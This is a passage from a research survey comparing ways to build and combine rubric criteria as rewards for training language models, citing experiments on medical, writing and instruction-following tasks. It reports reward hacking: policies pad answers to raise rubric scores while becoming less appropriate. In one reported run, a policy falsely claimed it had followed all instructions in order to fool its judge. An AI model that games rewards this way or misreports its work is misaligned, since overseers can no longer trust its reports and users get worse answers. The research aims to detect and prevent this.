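A developer can also look for gaps in a rubric before a policy learns to exploit them. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, had one model write a deliberately flawed answer that still met every criterion. In their simplest example, the rubric checks only that an answer names Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks. A second model confirmed that the flaw was serious, and a third revised the rubric. They kept the revision only if it lowered the flawed answer's score and a reviewing model approved it. The cycle ran for up to seven rounds.

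Each revised criterion must check a single requirement. This should also make it harder for a judge to give full credit when a response meets only half of a criterion, which was one of the most common errors in Mahmoud and colleagues' audit.

Across nine sets of answer pairs, equally weighted rubrics from this procedure picked the better answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written directly from the prompt and 74.0% for the best competing method. Describing possible flaws without writing a flawed answer gave 71.7%. The average JudgeBench rubric grew only from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria, so the gain came from better criteria rather than longer lists.

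Training with the repaired rubrics also produced better policies, which led in 13 of 15 combinations of policy and measure. On length-adjusted AlpacaEval, they beat policies trained with directly written rubrics by 6.2 points for Qwen2.5-3B, 3.4 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.7 for Qwen3-4B, so the gain may be small for more capable policies.

This evidence about reward hacking is only indirect. Yang and colleagues base their conclusion on gains that survived the adjustments for length and style, and they did not track the policies to see whether quality fell late in training. The attacker can also find only flaws that a model can predict, whereas training samples thousands of answers from the policy and reinforces those that score well.

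### Using two judges

A second judge might catch the mistakes that a policy learns to exploit in the first. Liu and colleagues tested this with implicit aggregation and found that simple averaging didn't help. Policies trained with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite alone and DeepSeek-V3.1 alone scored 29.6% and 33.8% on HealthBench, and a policy trained on the average of their ratings scored 30.7%.

Ignoring answers on which the two judges disagreed raised this to 34.7%. If their ratings differed by more than 30% of the scale, the answer got its group's average reward, so it had no effect on the update. The best result, 36.4%, came from DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini, with the same filter and more weight on the more confident judge. Each judge's weight was 1/(1 + variance), using the variance of its probability distribution over the possible ratings.

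One discarded answer shows why disagreement between the judges is informative. The rubric required a clear statement that nobody should override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow to her mother, but the answer argued that overriding it could be justified. GPT-4o-mini rated the answer 4.99 out of 5, while a newer DeepSeek model rated it 1.96. In a set of runs with these two judges, GPT-4o-mini rated 99.6% of the discarded answers higher than DeepSeek did, so the filter mostly removes answers that the more lenient judge's ratings would have reinforced.

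GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers, and this could have favoured policies trained with it. When a model from another company graded the same answers, the score of the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini alone fell from 33.9% to 30.8%, but the best two-judge policy's score fell only from 36.4% to 35.5% and remained the highest.

The filter is very sensitive to its threshold, which makes the size of the gain uncertain. On half of HealthBench, the DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini pair scored 33.1% without a filter, 23.5% with a threshold of 25%, 36.5% with 30%, and 33.7% with 35%. These jumps suggest that training runs differ a lot by chance. On GPQA-Diamond, the lead over the best single judge was 0.6 points and not statistically significant. This kind of filter also can't catch errors that both judges make, and Rao and Callison-Burch found that different judges often share errors.

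### Changing the criteria during training

Rubrics can also be updated as the policy changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend such updates on theoretical grounds when a reward leaves out something that matters. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), a model compares pairs of answers during training and turns the differences into new criteria. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did better when trained with these additions than with a fixed human rubric or an overall judge score. The test rubrics were fixed and included none of the new criteria, so the gain did not come from testing the model on criteria the method had added.

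New criteria can also target exploits directly. Chen and colleagues describe DR Tulu, a system for writing research reports that adds penalties during training for each new kind of reward hacking it detects. This could correct the imbalance between presence and absence criteria that Mahmoud and colleagues found, since nobody has to foresee every fault. But a person or model still has to notice each fault, and a judge that misses padding won't propose a penalty for it.

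If the model that writes the criteria is itself being trained, it may learn to write bad ones. *EvoRubric* (2026) limits this risk by adding new criteria to a fixed base rubric. The model that proposes them earns a reward for criteria that pass a fixed verifier's check and distinguish between the current answers. Rewarding criteria for distinguishing between answers is, like variance weighting, vulnerable to the judge's mistakes.

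Updating the rubric takes more computation. *EvoRubrics* (2026), a similarly named method that trains the policy and the rubric writer against each other, needs about 80 judge calls per step for 32 answers. A fixed rubric needs 32 calls, and adding criteria from pairwise comparisons needs 40. *MetaRubric* (2026) also revises rubrics in response to the policy's answers, and checks the results with three judges stronger than the one used in training. This guards against errors by the training judge, but judges that score by a rubric can still miss what the rubric leaves out.

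*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) had people compare 30 pairs of research reports without knowing which model had written them. They preferred reports from its policy to those from DR Tulu's, most clearly on factual support. Both policies were trained on rubrics, so the comparison shows that better criteria can produce reports that people prefer, but not how either policy compares with one trained on a holistic reward.

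According to *EvoRS* (2026), methods that update rubrics generally don't change how criteria are scored and combined. A new penalty for padding then becomes one more term in the sum, so a padded answer can still offset it by meeting enough other criteria.

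## Experiments that change only how criteria are combined

A weighted sum can't make a penalty cancel credit earned elsewhere, so an answer can offset the penalty by doing well on other criteria. Some experiments therefore keep the criteria and replace the sum. These experiments come closest to the psychologists' question. In an early test, Gunjal and colleagues found that a judge's overall score based on the rubric trained a better policy than the sum did.

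### Higher coverage, lower appropriateness

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) reports the most thorough test. Its main experiments trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on medical prompts with GRPO, using eight answers per prompt, 300 steps and three random seeds for each reward. A small judge model, Doubao-mini, read the whole checklist at once and marked each criterion yes or no.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro then gave each finished policy two HealthBench scores. The paper calls the usual score "rubric coverage" and the score on the physicians' held-out consensus criteria "appropriateness". One consensus criterion asks whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly instead of burying it in text.

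Training the 4B model on a weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. In a repeat run with regular checks, more than half of the fall in appropriateness came in the first 50 steps. Answers grew to about four times their original length. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

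Mahmoud and colleagues had seen a similar reversal and attributed it to what the rubrics left out. The new experiments tested whether summing the criterion scores was also a cause.

### Criteria that must hold together

The paper's method, ProRubric, divides a checklist into two to five groups that follow the phases of a medical consultation. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group. Let $q_i$ be 1 if the answer complies with criterion $i$, which for a penalty item means avoiding the fault. For group $I_k$, the formula is

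$$g_k = \prod_{i \in I_k} q_i, \qquad R_{\text{group}} = \frac{W_1 g_1 + \dots + W_K g_K}{W_1 + \dots + W_K}$$

where $K$ is the number of groups and $W_k$ is the total weight of the criteria in group $k$, ignoring minus signs. The product is 1 only if every $q_i$ is 1, so a single failure cancels the credit for the whole group. This makes it a simple case of what Meehl called configural scoring.

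In the bicarbonate example, suppose one group contains the formula, the safe dose and the reason for partial correction (14 points), and the other contains the three remaining items (8 points). The long answer without a safe dose now scores 8/22, or 0.36, and the terse answer with the safe dose scores 14/22, or 0.64. The sum had ranked the long answer higher. But if the step-by-step calculation and the reason for partial correction swap groups, the terse answer fails both groups and scores zero, while the long one scores 9/22. The author's choice of groups matters as much as the choice of weights does in a sum.

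Grouping also changes which improvements earn the most. If the policy meets each criterion independently with probability $p_i$, the expected reward rises with $p_i$ at the rate

$$\frac{W_k}{W_1 + \dots + W_K} \prod_{j \in I_k,\, j \neq i} p_j$$

Suppose one criterion in a group is a reminder to drink water, which the policy gives 90% of the time, and another is a correct decision about urgency, which it makes 30% of the time. A small improvement in the decision then earns three times as much reward as an equal improvement in the reminder. If the criteria were summed with equal weights, both improvements would earn the same reward.

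ProRubric also rewrites each group as a short description that ends with a "failure clause", a condition under which the group earns nothing whatever else the answer contains. In one example, a question about neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, 32 criteria become four groups: recognizing an emergency (59 points), possible causes (118), expected tests (36) and clear communication (20). The group on causes earns nothing if the answer names only harmless causes.

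This example also shows the method's weaknesses. An answer that misses the emergency but satisfies the other three groups still gets 174 of the 233 points, because the method adds the groups' points together. An answer also fails the emergency group if it omits advice not to eat or drink, even if it clearly sends the patient to hospital.

In practice, the judge in ProRubric reads each group's text and gives a single yes or no for the whole group, so no program multiplies separate verdicts. A formula then adds the groups' results. ProRubric therefore aggregates criteria implicitly within groups and explicitly across them.

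### Results for the medical policies

The table gives averages over three runs for the 4B model. Two of the rewards keep every criterion word for word and change only how the criteria are combined. One puts them into ProRubric's groups, and the other has the judge read the whole list and give a score from 1 to 10.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
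| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Same criteria, groups that must hold | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one holistic score | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 | 10,600 |
| ProRubric with partial credit for each group | 36.3 | 35.1 | 11,500 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 | 9,600 |
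| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |

Training on the sum lowered appropriateness by 28.1 points. Grouping the unchanged criteria recovered 8.9 of those points, and the holistic score recovered 10.7. On the 8B model, appropriateness was 62.5 before training, 29.5 after training on the sum, about 41 with the unchanged criteria in groups and 47.6 with the holistic score. This is the second experiment in which a judge combined the same criteria better than a formula did. Psychologists found the opposite with human experts. The three 4B policies trained on the holistic score scored almost identically (36.6, 36.7 and 36.8), so inconsistent judging doesn't seem to have made training erratic.

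Giving partial credit for each group worked about as well as requiring everything, so strictness doesn't explain the improvement. In all the better rewards, no criterion earns points on its own. The failure clauses may have helped a little, but their 2.3-point gain is within the variation between runs.

Changing the weights didn't help. The new weights tripled the value of critical criteria, removed points for formatting and duplicates, and added a small penalty for needless tests. In the earlier ten-criterion example, the decisive criterion needed more than six times the weight of each other criterion, so tripling may have been too little.

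The paper concludes that length isn't the cause either, because a tighter limit made answers 42% shorter and barely changed appropriateness. But those answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's. Other runs added a penalty for drifting from the original model, and the policies that this penalty kept under 5,000 characters scored between 48 and 54. Length may therefore matter more than the paper suggests, at least once answers are short enough for the main advice to stand out. In a separate test that limited both policies to 2,048 tokens per answer, a judge without a rubric preferred ProRubric's answers to the sum's in 83% of the medical pairs it could decide.

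The runs with a drift penalty also allow a fairer comparison of the two rewards. At one penalty strength, ProRubric reached 48.0 on appropriateness and 30.5 on coverage. The sum reached 49.3 on appropriateness only with a penalty four times as strong, and its coverage was then 28.4. At roughly equal appropriateness, ProRubric's coverage was about 2 points higher, a much smaller gap than the one between 36.8 and 26.0.

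Supervised fine-tuning did better than any of these rewards. The researchers trained the same model to imitate published answers, each with the highest rubric score of six candidates. The model reached 66.3 on appropriateness, with about the same coverage as ProRubric. Choosing among existing answers is closer to the task in the psychologists' studies, and rubrics seem safer when used that way. But the answers may also have come from a better writer than the 4B model, and imitation lowered the model's score on MedQA, a medical exam, by 5.7 points.

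### Editing answers before any training

The researchers also looked for bad incentives without training a policy. They took the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases, edited each in several ways, and measured how much the reward changed. The table uses a scale from 0 to 100.

| Edit | Weighted sum | Same criteria in groups | One holistic score | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a checklist item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +1.4 | +2.2 |
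| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −1.7 | −3.8 |
| Add an unwarranted, high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −4.5 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −1.2 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

Under the sum, naming an item raised the score by 7.3 points and deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9. If the effects add up, an answer that did both would score about 6 points higher. Under the other three rewards, the same combination would change the score by about a point at most.

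The needless test lowered the holistic score by 4.5 points, although no criterion forbade it and this reward had no failure clauses. The judge apparently detected a fault that wasn't on the list, like the clinician in Meehl's broken-leg example. This is direct evidence that overall judgment can add knowledge that the criteria lack.

None of the rewards strongly discouraged deleting the key recommendation. With grouped criteria, one reason may be that an answer whose emergency group already fails on a minor item loses no further points when the referral is deleted. This kind of test is easy enough to run on any rubric before training, though it can only find incentives that someone thinks to test.

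Adding correct, relevant but unrequested material earned 22.7 points under the medical sum. ProRubric also rewarded such additions, which helps explain why its policy still wrote answers more than three times as long as the untrained model's.

### How far the medical result holds

Every reward in the main medical comparison left appropriateness below the untrained model's 54.1. ProRubric limits the drop, but the drop is still large and has to be weighed against ProRubric's higher coverage.

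The size of that loss depends heavily on the judge:

| Reward, 4B medical policy | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna | Doubao-lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 33.7 | 78.0 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 14.4 | 69.8 |
| Same criteria, groups that must hold | 34.9 | 22.4 | 73.9 |
| Same criteria, one holistic score | 36.7 | 21.6 | 77.8 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 20.3 | 75.9 |

All three judges ranked the sum last, which is good evidence against it. They disagree about which alternative is best and how much harm training did. Doubao-lite comes from the same family as the judge that gave the rewards, so it may make the same mistakes that the policy learned to exploit in that judge. DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with physicians' verdicts slightly less than physicians agreed with one another (balanced F1 of 0.62 versus 0.65).

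Judging without a rubric, DeepSeek and GPT-5.6-luna both preferred the untrained medical model to the one trained on the sum, in 66% and 94% of decided pairs respectively. DeepSeek preferred the untrained model to ProRubric's policy in only 33% of pairs, but GPT-5.6-luna still preferred the untrained model in 80%.

Missing criteria matter as well as how the criteria are summed. The researchers added one item to every checklist, requiring the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. Appropriateness with the sum rose from 26.0 to 34.2, about the same gain as from grouping the original criteria. It rose to 43.1 with ProRubric and 44.1 with the holistic score. The item covers nearly the same things as the physicians' criteria, so some improvement was likely, but the result supports Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation as well as the paper's own.

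To compare medicine with other fields, the researchers scored 200 prompts in each field on four general qualities: answering the main request first, fitting the user's situation, including only useful material, and separating supported claims from uncertain ones. The changes below are averages over three runs of the 4B model.

| Field | Untrained score | Change with the sum | Change with ProRubric |
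|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 50.0 | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | 52.2 | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | 45.6 | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | 38.9 | +16.0 | +24.3 |

Writing improved even under the plain sum, and the paper leaves the reason open. A sum clearly doesn't make answers worse in every field.

In science, combining the unchanged criteria differently recovered at most 3.2 of the 11.2 points lost, while ProRubric recovered 7.5, so ProRubric's rewritten descriptions must also have contributed. The science rubrics also require substantive steps, such as deriving a threshold energy, which a policy can't satisfy by mentioning a term. It's unclear how much harm summing the criteria did in science, because the judges disagreed. DeepSeek picked the trained policy in 262 of 300 pairs and judged its completeness worth the extra length, while GPT-5.6-luna usually picked the untrained model.

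No policy in the paper learned from a reward without a rubric, so the results show that a judge can combine a given list of criteria better than a sum does, but they don't show whether the judge needed the list.

### All-or-nothing rewards for detailed instructions

The strictest alternative to summing criteria is to reward only answers that meet all of them. *AdvancedIF* (2025) tested this on Llama 4 Maverick, using rubrics for prompts with many explicit instructions. It compared three rewards: 1 for meeting every criterion and 0 otherwise, the share of criteria met, and the average of the two. The table gives the percentage of test answers that met every criterion.

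| Reward | Complex instructions | Earlier turns of a conversation | System instructions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 60.7 | 51.0 | 42.4 | 51.4 |
| All or nothing | 66.4 | 56.4 | 51.5 | 58.1 |
| Share met | 49.8 | 64.4 | 46.5 | 53.6 |
| Average of the two | 55.7 | 53.3 | 49.5 | 52.8 |

The paper reports an average of 55.7 for the mixed reward, but that reward's three scores average 52.8, which makes it the worst. The test also uses the all-or-nothing rule, which favours the all-or-nothing reward. Training on the share of criteria met still scored 8 points higher on instructions from earlier turns, and the paper doesn't explain why.

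*Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) makes a broader comparison, using three smaller policies, four benchmarks, and programs to check requirements such as length. All-or-nothing training did better than training on the share of requirements met in 15 of 21 comparisons. These included six of the nine where the test itself measured the share met, so the choice of test can't fully explain the lead. Many of the differences were small. The largest was on Llama3.2-3B, where training on the share met became unstable and scored 56.9 on one benchmark, against 66.8 for all-or-nothing training.

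All-or-nothing scoring suits tasks with several explicit instructions because users normally want all of them followed. By contrast, a medical checklist with 30 items usually includes some that a good answer can leave out.

*Rubrics to Tokens* also addresses a problem with summing criteria that no choice of weights can fix. Two answers that meet different halves of a list get the same reward, and GRPO then gives every token in an answer the same credit. *Rubrics to Tokens* trained a second model to identify which tokens were responsible for meeting or failing each requirement, and gave those tokens extra credit or blame. Adding this token-level credit to the all-or-nothing reward raised the share of IFEval prompts that Qwen2.5-7B followed completely from 79.7% to 82.3%.

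### Credit that depends on other criteria

Grouping treats all the criteria in a group alike, but often only one of them depends on another. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes GEAR, a method that represents such dependencies separately. "False credit" is their term for points that an answer gets for one criterion even though it fails another that the first depends on, such as credit for using evidence when the facts are wrong.

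Before training, a language model reads each prompt and its rubric and draws arrows from criteria to those that depend on them. There are three kinds of arrow, each with a number $\lambda$ for the share of credit that survives if the earlier criterion fails. A weak prerequisite leaves 0.6 and a strong one 0.2. An activation arrow leaves nothing, because the later criterion applies only if the earlier one holds. If the judge gives criterion $i$ a probability $p_i$ of being met, GEAR reduces it to

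$$\hat{q}_i = p_i \prod_{j \in \mathrm{Pa}(i)} \big(\hat{q}_j + (1-\hat{q}_j)\lambda_{ji}\big)$$

where $\mathrm{Pa}(i)$ contains the criteria on which $i$ directly depends. The reward is then the usual weighted sum, with $\hat{q}_i$ in place of the verdicts.

Suppose the safe dose is a strong prerequisite for the step-by-step calculation in the bicarbonate rubric. The judge is 90% sure that an answer shows the calculation and 10% sure that it gives the safe dose. The calculation counts as $0.9 \times (0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.2) = 0.25$ instead of 0.9. If the judge's confidence in the safe dose rises from 45% to 55%, the calculation's value rises only from 0.50 to 0.58. With a hard gate at 50%, the same change would move the calculation from no credit to full credit.

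Lv and colleagues trained two policies with GRPO on medical, writing and legal tasks. Qwen3-8B gave the rewards and the larger Qwen3-32B graded the results. The table gives average rubric scores over the three fields, from three runs each.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Hard gates on the same arrows | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| Sum, with the conditions written into the criteria | 69.9 | 70.4 |
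| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

Placing the dependency arrows at random gave 65.6 on Qwen2.5-7B, slightly below summing the criteria, so GEAR's gain depends on sensible dependencies and not just on reducing credit. Rewriting each criterion to include its condition achieved about half of that gain, and is a simple option for a developer who wants to keep the sum.

The tests used rubric scores, so training on a sum of the criteria did not give the best results even when the evaluation was also a sum. One possible reason is that the arrows help catch some of the judge's errors. If a judge accepts a conclusion but rejects the fact it depends on, one of the two verdicts may well be wrong.

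These scores don't show whether GEAR prevents the kind of damage found in medicine, because Lv and colleagues didn't use held-out criteria like the physicians' consensus items. They also had people compare 250 pairs of answers without knowing which method had produced each one, and these people chose GEAR's answer in 72.9% of the pairs that weren't ties. But they judged how well the answers seemed to fit the rubric, not whether an expert would consider them correct.

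Hard gates did worse than the sum here, while grouping did better than the sum in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. The most likely explanation is how the gates handle a judge's mistakes. The hard gates in the GEAR experiment applied a threshold to separate verdicts from an 8-billion-parameter model, so one error could remove valid credit from several later criteria. When human annotators said the prerequisite was met, hard gates kept only 23% of the credit that depended on it, while GEAR kept 65%. In the grouping experiment, the judge considered the criteria together and could disregard a trivial omission.

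GEAR can only lower the credit for a criterion. It can't represent that two criteria are alternatives, or that a contract should either define and use a term or do neither. It also can't add a criterion that the rubric lacks.

### Strictness, sparse signals and judge errors

The table compares the ways of combining criteria on three properties that affect training.

| Method | Can other criteria make up for a failure? | How often do answers tie? | What can one wrong verdict change? |
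|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Yes | Less often than with strict gates | The points for one criterion |
| All or nothing | No | Most often | The whole reward |
| Groups that must hold | Only if they are in other groups | In between | The points for one group |
| GEAR | Yes, but dependent criteria count for less | Rarely, because scores are continuous | One criterion and those that depend on it |
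| One holistic score | The judge decides | Depends on how much of the scale the judge uses | The whole reward |

Ties become a serious problem when an answer must meet every criterion on a long list. If a policy meets each of 28 criteria independently 80% of the time, it meets them all in 0.2% of its answers, and only about 1.5% of groups of eight answers would contain a success. ProRubric with a single group did better, presumably because the judge read a summary instead of enforcing every item. Even so, in about two-thirds of its answer groups every answer received the same reward, which gives GRPO no learning signal.

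A better judge also reduces the disadvantage of summing yes-or-no verdicts. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* measured how often the highest reward went to one of the best answers. With Mistral-7B as the judge, this happened 68% of the time when the reward was a count of yes verdicts and 87% of the time when it was based on the judge's confidence. With the stronger Qwen3.6-27B, the rates were 95% and 96%.

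Strict rules are also more sensitive to single wrong verdicts. Yu and colleagues set the whole reward to zero if an answer fails an essential criterion. They trained a judge that was right on 95.0% of criteria, but it got every criterion right for only 87.3% of answers, which had about three criteria each. With ten criteria per answer, that share would fall to 60% if the error rate stayed the same and errors were independent. They didn't test the zero-reward rule separately from the rest of their method, so its effect on training is unknown.

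*AdvancedIF* suggests that the judge's errors may instead do more harm under a fractional reward. This could happen because all-or-nothing scoring ignores most mistakes on answers that fail anyway, while a fractional reward can rank one of two equally flawed answers higher because of a mistaken verdict. But under all-or-nothing scoring, a policy that fools the judge receives the full reward. In early runs of that experiment, the policy added claims that it had followed all the instructions. The researchers stopped this by training a more accurate judge and adding a criterion against such claims.

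A holistic score avoids errors that come from multiplying or adding separate verdicts. A developer who trains on a holistic score can still monitor the policy by having a judge check each criterion separately on a sample of answers, without including those verdicts in the reward.
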